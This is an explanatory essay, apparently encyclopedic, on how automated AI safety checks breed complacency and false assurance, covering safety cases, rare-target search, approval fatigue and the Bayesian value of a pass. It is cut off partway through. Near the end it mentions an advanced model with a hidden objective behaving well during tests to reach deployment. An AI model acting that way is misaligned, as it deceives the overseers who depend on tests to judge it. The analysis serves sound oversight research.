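# Automation complacency and false assurance in continuous safety pipelines

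## What a continuous safety pipeline does and what a passing result claims

A continuous safety pipeline is a set of automated tests, thresholds and monitors that an organisation runs whenever a system changes and while people use it. Software teams have long rerun a fixed set of tests whenever a programmer changes the code, and companies that build or deploy AI systems now do the same for safety. Before an update reaches users, the pipeline tests, for example, whether the new version still refuses dangerous requests or still prevents one customer from seeing another's records. The results appear on a dashboard, usually in green and red.

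People who work with a dashboard of automated safety checks can develop automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it usually works. Their organisation may then have false assurance, which is confidence in safety that its evidence does not justify. Neither outcome is inevitable. Whether passing checks justify confidence depends on what they measure and on the reasoning that connects "passed" to "safe", which people seldom write down.

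### From a change to the dashboard

In this invented example, a company's AI assistant answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and issues small refunds. The company updates the assistant every week and releases each update to all customers when 40 checks pass. A check is an automated test or monitor that returns pass or fail.

Each cycle starts with a change, such as engineers retraining the model, rewording its standing instructions, connecting a new tool or refreshing the documents it searches. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications also depend on another firm's model, which that firm may update without notice. A pipeline that starts only when the company's own engineers change something will miss those updates.

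The new version then goes through the evaluation suite, the set of tests that the company runs before release, which accounts for 34 of the 40 checks in the example. One of these checks sends 500 prompts in which a user tries to get into somebody else's account, and a grading program marks each answer. Suppose the assistant discloses something in 3 of the 500. The company set the passing threshold at 1%, so 3 disclosures (0.6%) count as a pass, and 5 would too. The threshold reflects a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. If customers make 5,000 such attempts a week, and their attempts resemble the test prompts, a 0.6% rate means 30 disclosures a week even though the check passed.

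Other thresholds are relative and require the new version to do no worse than the last one, within statistical error. These can miss a slow decline. If an assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests and that rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a week, it will be below 90% after half a year, although a 500-prompt test could not reliably detect any single week's drop.

A gate is a rule that blocks a release when a check fails. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such systems and describes how engineers build gates from "compliance as code". Engineers translate legal, safety and ethical requirements into machine-readable rules, which a policy engine evaluates at set points in the pipeline. The gate blocks any update that misses a safety threshold or whose origin the engine cannot verify.

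When the 34 tests pass, the company gives the new version to 1% of its customers for a day. The remaining six checks are monitors that check this limited release for signals such as unusual refund totals, complaints, and shifts in the kinds of questions customers ask. If the assistant holds 100,000 conversations a day, the trial covers about 1,000 of them, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will probably not show up. If none of the six monitors raises an alert, the company releases the update to everyone and keeps the monitors running.

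Monitoring matters more for machine learning than for most software because a model can get worse without failing outright. Nirujan and colleagues note that a model's performance may decline when incoming data change, while processor and memory readings stay normal. Engineers therefore compare the statistics of current inputs and outputs with past ones. A statistical alarm shows that something has shifted but often gives little indication of the cause, because a parsing error and a change of season can look alike in the data.

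The pipeline ends at a dashboard, where a green result means that every check passed. It reduces thousands of graded answers to 40 pass-or-fail results, then combines those into one. A check that finds three disclosures in 500 answers shows the same colour as a check that finds none.

### Why organisations automate the work

If each of the 34 tests uses 500 prompts, the suite produces 17,000 answers a week. Reading them by hand at one minute each would take 283 hours, which is full-time work for about seven people, and their standards would shift as they tired during the week. An automated suite applies the same prompts and threshold to every version, so results can be compared from week to week.

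OpenAI revised its policy for severe risks in April 2025. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built a growing suite of automated evaluations to keep up. It kept expert-led "deep dives" alongside them.

Automated checks also catch regressions, which are things that used to work but no longer do. A person trying out the new assistant will look at the feature that changed, while the suite also retests the other features, including those nobody thought the change could affect. Once the assistant is in use, monitors can react faster than any reviewer. Nirujan and colleagues cite a security system that reportedly detected a shift in its data within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second.

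Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in assurance. They still argue, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), that engineers should embrace greater automation, because AI systems and knowledge of their risks change too fast for a safety argument that people revise by hand only occasionally. However, few of the studies in Nirujan and colleagues' review follow a pipeline through long operation in a real business. Most offer architectures, prototypes or controlled experiments.

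### Safety cases and the indicators that feed them

A dashboard lists results but doesn't explain why they are enough. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries supply that explanation in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has objectives (what "safe enough" requires), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer applies. Readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. In a sketch for an advanced general-purpose model, Buhl and colleagues set the objective as a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No test can measure that chance directly, so the argument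 has to link it, through intermediate claims, to something a test can measure.

The objectives matter because the word "safe" has no fixed meaning without them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points this out in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which defines "safe" by reference to the safety case and so lets whoever writes the safety case decide what the word means. If the company with the 40 checks never wrote down any objectives, "safe to release" can only mean "40 checks passed", and calling a release safe adds nothing to saying that it passed the checks.

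Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

UL 4600 connects the argument to measurement through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For the assistant, the claim might be "customers cannot obtain each other's data", measured by confirmed disclosures per 100,000 conversations, with a threshold of one. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out that, under this definition, a claim is false if its indicator crosses the threshold but may still be false if it doesn't, because the indicator catches only some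 of the ways the claim could fail. They add that a safety case is usually too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim.

Traditionally, a safety case was a document for winning approval. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), the researcher Ewen Denney describes the common criticism that people "get it approved and then forget about it". Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli had already proposed an alternative, the dynamic safety case, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). It links live measurements to the claims they bear on, so that a reading outside its bounds prompts engineers to revise the argument or the system.

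*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), a later paper from Denney's group at NASA's Ames Research Center, works through the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along the runway centre line. The target is at most one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. Denney and Pai divide that target among the events that could lead to a departure and the barriers that should prevent it, such as emergency braking, and give each event and barrier its own indicator.

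Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, add a rule for revising probability estimates. Suppose the design assumes that a precursor event occurs m = 2 times in N = 1,000 runs, a probability p = m/N of 0.002. Over the next k = 500 runs, the allowance is t = k × p = 1 event. If engineers count one event or none, they keep the estimate. If they count four, they raise it to (2 + 4)/(1,000 + 500) = 0.004 and use the new estimate to recalculate the risk of an accident. If that risk exceeds the target, operation stops.

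A dynamic safety case does much more than change the colour of a status light. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, from December 2025, found few practical applications of such cases. An organisation can easily have live measurements but no safety argument for them to update, like the company with the 40 checks.

### From "all 40 passed" to "safe to release"

Written out, the company's weekly reasoning runs like this:

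1. All 40 checks returned a pass for this version.
2. So this version met 40 thresholds, in testing and in one day of limited release.
3. So it poses no risk that the company would refuse to accept.
4. So it is safe to release to all customers.

Almost all the difficulty is in getting from line 2 to line 3. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim ("we ran this test and found no errors") from the useful claim people want to draw from it ("the program has no code of this faulty kind"). For conventional software, an established theory of testing can justify the step from the measured claim to the useful one. In 2024 they found no such theory for AI, and they judged that random testing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) give very low confidence.

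Lee and colleagues illustrate inductive reasoning with an updated language model whose two predecessors had been in safe use for over a year. Because the new model meets or exceeds its predecessors' safety benchmarks, one infers that it is safe too. They caution that confidence in this inference depends on how well the test conditions represent and cover real use, and that past results cannot guarantee future behaviour.

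The colour scheme of a dashboard makes the gap easy to overlook. In the scheme that Denney and colleagues describe, a parent claim is green only if all its sub-claims are green. That is sensible as a rule for withholding green. Read backwards, as permission to believe the parent claim whenever everything below it is green, it works only if the sub-claims together entail the parent. Bloomfield and Rushby demand exactly that of each step in an argument, and they have engineers state as separate "side-claims" whatever conditions the step needs. The 40-check inference needs five:

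1. The checks ran on this version and could have failed. A test script that crashed and left last week's result on the board shows a pass, and so does a grading program that accepts every answer.
2. The checks cover the risks that exist now. If the company wrote its suite in January and let the assistant issue refunds in March, 40 passes may contain no information about refund fraud.
3. Nobody tuned the system to the checks. Engineers who train on the test prompts, or build ten candidate versions and keep the one with the best score, end up with a score that overstates how the assistant treats prompts it has never met.
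4. The assumptions behind the checks still hold. The grading program still agrees with careful human graders, for instance, and customers still write in the languages that the prompts use.
5. Someone can still say no.

None of the 40 lights shows whether these conditions hold, though a company can add instruments for some of them. Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One raises an alarm when a loss occurs even though no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold, which reveals a gap in coverage. Because this alarm comes after the loss, somebody still has to examine the conditions beforehand.

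Unlike the other conditions, a person's power to refuse affects the release decision rather than the evidence. If any of the other conditions fails, every check can still pass, and the gate blocks an update only when a check fails. Someone outside the gate then has to be able to stop the update. OpenAI's 2025 arrangement allowed for this. A group of internal safety leaders reviewed the safeguards and could recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership decided. Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies acknowledge the need for human review, but fewer provide a concrete way to assign responsibility for it or to include a human decision in the workflow. In the invented company, the fortieth pass automatically triggers the full release, so an engineer with doubts has to find someone willing to halt an update that is already being released.

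## Why people stop questioning checks that usually pass

Someone who can halt a release will do so only if they notice a reason to. In the invented company, that person sees 40 green lights every week, and after a year will probably look at them less closely than at the start. Psychologists have studied this behaviour for decades, mostly in pilots, plant operators and baggage screeners, and they distinguish two failures.

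Automation complacency is a failure to look at the evidence behind a passing check. Suppose the release engineer used to read a sample of the answers behind the account-access check, but stopped in spring because the sample never contained anything interesting. In June the grading program breaks and starts accepting every answer. The transcripts now contain disclosures that any reader would spot, but nobody opens them because the check still passes.

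Automation bias means following an automated system's output over other available evidence. For example, if a customer complains that the assistant read out a stranger's address, an engineer who sees that the account-access check passed might decide that the customer must be confused. OpenAI had similarly conflicting evidence in April 2025, when some testers thought an update to its GPT-4o model felt slightly off while the update's evaluations looked good.

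Researchers also divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice from a machine, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A dashboard that is wrongly green leads mainly to errors of omission. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency and bias overlap and that both depend heavily on where people direct their attention. They found both in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not cure complacency.

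### Steady machines and rare targets

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. The 40 participants completed four 30-minute sessions on a PC flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

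After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than the people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were poor, so a machine can apparently lower people's guard by being consistent, even if it performs badly. The effect also depended on workload, since people whose only task was watching the system detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A release engineer who glances at the dashboard between other jobs is in the position of the people who also had to steer and manage fuel.

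Ten years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had predicted much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) summarises her central irony as being that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Bainbridge also saw that an alarm only partly solves the problem of a supervisor's wandering attention, because somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

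In a second line of experiments, people do look, but what they are looking for is almost never there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial baggage images. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

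Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested expert mammogram readers. The readers missed 30% of cancers under ordinary clinical conditions, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. People miss an even larger share when targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

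The searchers see as well as before but have become more reluctant to report a target. Psychologists measure these two things separately, using the hit rate H (the share of targets a person reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of empty images in which the person reports a target). Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the person tells targets from other things, where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Someone with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of empty images. If the criterion moves to 0.8 while sensitivity stays at 2, false alarms fall to about 4% and misses rise to 42%.

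In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets became rare, people's criterion moved towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger effects, a sign of possible publication bias.

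Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each image whether they had been right. They suggest that when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. Uneventful releases probably have a similar effect on release engineers.

The account-access test described earlier had 3 disclosures in 500 answers, a rate of 0.6%, which is well within the range where searchers do badly. A person who reread all 500 answers and missed disclosures as often as the mammogram readers missed cancers would overlook about one of the three. This is only a rough estimate, since reading a transcript differs from scanning an image.

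### How reliability and false alarms both reduce scrutiny

Improving a check can leave an organisation no safer if people respond by reviewing less. Suppose a check wrongly passes five bad updates a year, and a reviewer catches four of them and one gets through. Engineers then improve the check until it wrongly passes only one bad update a year. The reviewer reads transcripts week after week without finding anything, and stops reading them. One bad update a year still gets through. The organisation has saved the reviewer's time, but it probably believes it has become five times safer.

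Reviewers who stop reading the assistant's answers also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned. When the check fails, the person called in to judge the answers may not have read any for a year.

Frequent false alarms can lead to the same neglect as checks that usually pass. Suppose the company's six monitors each take a reading every hour, about 1,000 readings a week, and each reading has a 2% chance of raising a false alert. That makes about 20 false alerts a week. If a real fault occurs once in ten weeks, engineers see about 200 false alerts for each real one, and an engineer who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 99.5% of the time. Designers often cause this problem by choosing an alarm threshold without considering how rare real faults are.

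People who work with AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages) call this problem approval fatigue. Many agents ask permission before certain actions, and nearly all of those requests are harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, because users who get used to the prompts start approving actions without scrutiny.

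*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide, so a more attentive user would not have done much better. For example, a request to run a script named "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

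Software practitioners describe similar pressures in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They gave up reviewing their agents' work because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. A long run of approvals in a log may therefore be poor evidence of whether users trust the agent.

### People who review AI output

Several studies from 2026 measured how well people check the work of current AI systems. In the one closest to a safety pipeline, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many had done some checking, but it was too generic to expose the particular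 fault, and some saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

In interviews before that experiment, people who use AI every day described checking its work less over time. One had checked carefully at first, then decided that the system was doing a good job and could be left alone. Another said they didn't look at much of what the agent did "unless it is not working". Some had cut back on purpose, while others realized they had done so only when something went visibly wrong, such as when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

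People who are careful in one kind of review aren't necessarily careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the less careful code reviewers, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, so the agents with the most freedom may well be checked the least.

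Showing people more information when they approve a request does help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the original instructions and a full history of the agent's actions approved 33%, and those whose display also connected the relevant steps approved 24%. The evidence for a difference between the last two groups was inconclusive. With the extra information, the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to more than 30. Because half the requests were unsafe, the volunteers also had good reason to be alert. People at work, who might meet one unsafe request in a thousand, could do considerably worse.

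A clearer display can also raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent leaves of its work. In a test with 12 people, users found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right.

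Medical studies have measured automation bias more directly, by recording what people think before and after they see the machine's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with the help of a language model. But when the model's advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 92% when it did not. They accepted correct advice 77% of the time when it had such a citation and 34% when it did not. The citation seems to have made them more willing to believe the model whether it was right or wrong.

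The effect is not always large. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In another 29, they corrected their own mistake. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, but the resulting errors were apparently larger under time pressure.

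Most of these studies used tasks designed for the study or relied on self-reports. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the field, which has only begun to examine how people oversee AI systems in their actual work. None of the experiments followed a release engineer through a year of passing checks.

### When looking less often is sensible

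In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged the idea of complacency, arguing that a missed failure does not prove it. Attention is limited, so someone who watches a reliable system closely is neglecting something else. Even a person who looks at the system at the best possible rate will miss some failures, because they will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To prove complacency, one has to work out how often the person should have looked and find that they looked less often.

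Suppose, as an idealised case, that inspecting a check takes c hours, the check silently breaks with probability λ per week, and each week with a broken check does harm worth h hours of work. If an engineer inspects the check every n weeks and always notices when it has broken, a break goes unnoticed for n/2 weeks on average. The expected loss per week, counting both inspection time and harm, is c/n + λhn/2 hours, which is lowest when n = √(2c/(λh)).

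Suppose an inspection takes one hour and the check being inspected breaks once in 100 weeks. If a broken check does eight hours' worth of harm a week, perhaps because it only monitors the assistant's tone, the best interval between inspections is √(2/0.08), or five weeks. If the check becomes four times as reliable, the interval doubles to ten weeks, so it is right to inspect a better check less often. But if the check guards customers' account data and a broken one does 800 hours' worth of harm a week, the formula gives half a week, which means inspecting it at every release. An engineer who inspects both checks every five weeks is therefore complacent only about the account check.

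The 1993 simulator experiment does not meet Moray and Inagaki's standard, because detection rates alone cannot show whether people looked as often as they should have. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey came closer in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the researchers recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis they looked at. Participants checked too little of it, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least, although not everyone who checked too little went wrong.

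A company can collect the same kind of evidence by logging who opens the transcripts behind a passing check, and how often, and comparing the log with a schedule it worked out in advance. People who sample sensibly should also check more closely when the stakes are higher. The survey by Wu and colleagues found a pattern that fits complacency better. For six of seven kinds of agent action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving the action without close review more often than other developers did. The survey can't show why, and these developers may have had other safeguards.

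Usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fit Moray and Inagaki's account better. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved their attention from routine approvals to the moments that need it, although the records do not show whether they interrupted at the right times.

The programmers who missed silent defects were also highly confident, which suggests that they were not sampling deliberately. Someone who samples deliberately knows what they have not checked and should be less sure of it. Infrequent checking is also hard to defend as rational in practice, because the formula requires the failure rate λ. An organisation that has stopped verifying passing results cannot estimate λ, and will tend to assume that a check never fails because it never seems to.

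### What has been tried, and how well it worked

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

Awareness of the risk alone seems to do little to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In the survey of developers, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve actions more carelessly.

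Training reduces complacency more when people experience failures. Bahner and colleagues let some participants see the diagnostic aid go wrong during training, and those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some complacency remained. A release engineer could train in a similar way by working through a few past or staged updates that passed every check but were unsafe.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other aspects of the task, such as response time, did not have this benefit. A bonus for shipping every week similarly makes a release manager accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

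Incentives and observation have partly helped people detect rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that filming people while they searched improved their detection in general, but they still did worse on rare targets than on common ones. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, though how often a target appeared still affected them more than the reward did.

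Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed to remove the effect, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Adding a second reader helped in one study but not in another.

Varying reliability every ten minutes worked in the 1993 experiment, but no company would deliberately weaken a safety check to keep its engineers alert. Seeded targets achieve something similar without weakening the check. Someone plants known examples among the real material so that the reviewer regularly finds something, then tells them whether they caught each one. Airports do this with software that adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag.

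According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues tested a version that scatters the seeded targets through the work. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 seeded displays to 250 real ones improved detection of the real targets, and this time false alarms stayed below 2.2%. When people looked for both Ts and Os in a further experiment, detection improved mostly for the letter the researchers seeded more often. Another experiment indicated that seeding works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the gain.

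So a company that plants disclosures of home addresses among the transcripts should expect its reviewers to get better at noticing home addresses. They may not get better at noticing when an assistant confirms a customer's diagnosis by the way it declines to discuss it. Seeding has also been disappointing in practical settings. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

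Seeding lets the company estimate what share of disclosures reviewers catch, which it otherwise couldn't measure. If reviewers find 20 of 25 planted disclosures, they are catching about 80% of disclosures of that kind. A falling rate is an early sign that their attention is slipping. Separately, engineers can plant faults to test the automated checks.

Changing the order of work takes less effort than any of this. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on AI-assisted decisions which found that people rely less on an AI system's recommendation when they have to decide before they see it. In the invented company, the release engineer could read 20 transcripts and write down whether to release the update before opening the dashboard. This would give the engineer a judgement formed without the dashboard and a written record of any disagreement with it, although 20 transcripts will rarely include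 a fault that occurs in 0.6% of answers.

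## Working out how much a passing result should change your mind

The probative value of a result is how much it should change someone's belief about whether a system is safe. Some checks would pass whether or not the system was safe, so a pass from one of them has no probative value, even for an alert reviewer who reads the evidence behind every check.

### Probative blindness

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for cases where safety activities provide unwarranted assurance. They find it both in accidents examined in hindsight and in everyday safety work.

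Probative blindness differs from automation complacency. The engineer who stopped reading transcripts could have caught the disclosures by starting again, but reading every transcript will not help if the test prompts never trigger the fault. Confirmation bias is closer to probative blindness. Reiman and Rollenhagen describe it as the human tendency to seek confirmation and avoid disconfirmation, and say organisations should continuously work to override it. This bias may well lead an engineer to choose a check that cannot fail, but an unbiased engineer can also inherit that check from a predecessor and trust it in good faith.

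Safety engineers do not always make this distinction clearly. In the mailing-list post *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, Bishop (2014) described a talk on probative blindness as being about "people ignoring or not seeking contrary evidence" and thought the idea could well apply to the Boeing fire.

The loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, shows how an elaborate safety exercise can reassure people without telling them much. In September 2006, fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe while the aircraft was over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The aircraft had a safety case, and investigators listed reliance on safety cases among the main factors behind the loss, according to MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. Haddon-Cave,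 the judge who led the official review, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A safety case that starts from that assumption will probably end in approval whether or not fuel can reach a hot pipe.

Audits and training can have a similar effect. Scimex's *'Illusion of certainty' means more Pike Rivers are likely* reports a study of the New Zealand coal mine where a methane explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The researchers suggest that safety training, auditors and well-qualified staff may have given the mine's managers an "illusion of certainty".

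In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) worry that AI developers could repeat the mistake. Many proposed safety cases for advanced models argue that a finished system is safe because its developer tested it and found no problem. That result is good evidence only if the tests would probably have found a problem had there been one. In aerospace, the argument also rests on engineering decisions made throughout development.

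Safety activities that provide little evidence can survive for years because they serve other purposes. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that safety work is primarily a performance and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose. In the invented company, a weekly report of 40 passes may reassure customers and let a manager sign off a release. The report would do both just as well if the checks were worthless, so people who use it for those purposes have little reason to find out whether the checks work.

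### What one pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, lets you calculate exactly how much a passing result should change your mind. Suppose 20% of a company's updates contain a serious defect, and its evaluation suite passes 99% of sound updates. The value of a pass then depends on what share of defective updates also pass.

If 200 of 1,000 updates are defective, an update has a 20% chance of being defective before it is tested. A weak test suite passes 90% of the defective updates and 99% of the sound ones, so 180 defective and 792 sound updates pass. The chance that an update which passed is defective is then 180/972, or about 18.5%. A strong suite passes only 10% of the defective updates and the same 792 sound ones, which lowers the chance to 20/812, or about 2.5%, although a pass looks the same from either suite.

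The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds of a defect after a pass = odds before × (share of defective systems that pass ÷ share of sound systems that pass)

The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, for the weak suite and 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10, for the strong suite. The closer this ratio is to 1, the less a pass should change anyone's mind.

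A fail from the weak suite is much more informative than a pass. Only 28 of the 1,000 updates fail, and 20 of those are defective, so a fail raises the chance of a defect from 20% to 71%. This may explain why engineers can trust a weak suite for years. They remember that most of the updates it stopped were defective, and they may never hear about the 180 defective updates it let through.

A result can also be strong evidence for one claim and no evidence for another. A pass on the account-access test is evidence that the assistant protects customers' data, but not that it resists refund fraud. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural tests suit claims that break down into specific parts, but give only fragile evidence that an advanced model has no hidden objectives. A model with a hidden objective might behave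 well throughout a test to reach deployment. It would then pass about as often as a harmless model, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

### Ten passes of the same suite

Suppose the company runs the weak suite on an unchanged system for ten nights, and it passes every time. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio ten times gives odds of 0.25 × (0.90/0.99)¹⁰, or about 0.096, which is roughly a 9% chance of a defect. That is less than half the starting chance, and the reduction seems to have taken only computing time.

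The multiplication is valid only if each run has an independent chance of catching the defect. Suppose instead that the suite always catches the fault in one of every eleven defective systems, and that its prompts never test for the faults in the other ten. Those ten pass 99% of the time, as sound systems do, so the suite still passes 90% of defective systems on any one night (10/11 × 99% = 90%). The first pass rules out every fault the suite can catch. Any defective system that remains is as likely as a sound one to pass the other nine runs, so the chance of a defect stays at 18.5% whether the system passes ten nights in a row or a thousand.

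Whether repeating a check helps depends on what changes between runs. Suppose a fault makes the assistant disclose an address for one in every 1,000 ways of asking, and the check fails if it finds a single disclosure. A run of 500 randomly chosen prompts has about a 39% chance of catching the fault. Ten nightly runs raise that chance to 99% if each uses new random prompts, but it stays at 39% if they all use the same 500.

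Different checks can also share a weakness. If one grading program marks all 34 tests in the invented company's suite and accepts any answer that begins with an apology, an assistant that apologises before reading out an address could pass all 34. Counting these passes as 34 separate pieces of evidence would repeat the mistake of treating ten nights' results as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Engineers also need to know about unreported runs. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) examines a safety argument based on a system having passed a number of tests in a row. It replaces the claim "passed N tests" with the more precise claim that there were N successive successes "and no other failures", and adds a separate argument that the test procedure is sound. The added condition matters when engineers rerun a failed test, hoping the failure was a fluke. If they give every update up to three independent attempts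 at the strong suite, the share of defective updates that eventually pass rises from 10% to 27%, and the chance that a passing update is defective rises from 2.5% to 6.3%.

### What an average can hide

Averages pose a different problem, because they can be accurate and favourable while the system has a serious fault. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports favourable averages from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

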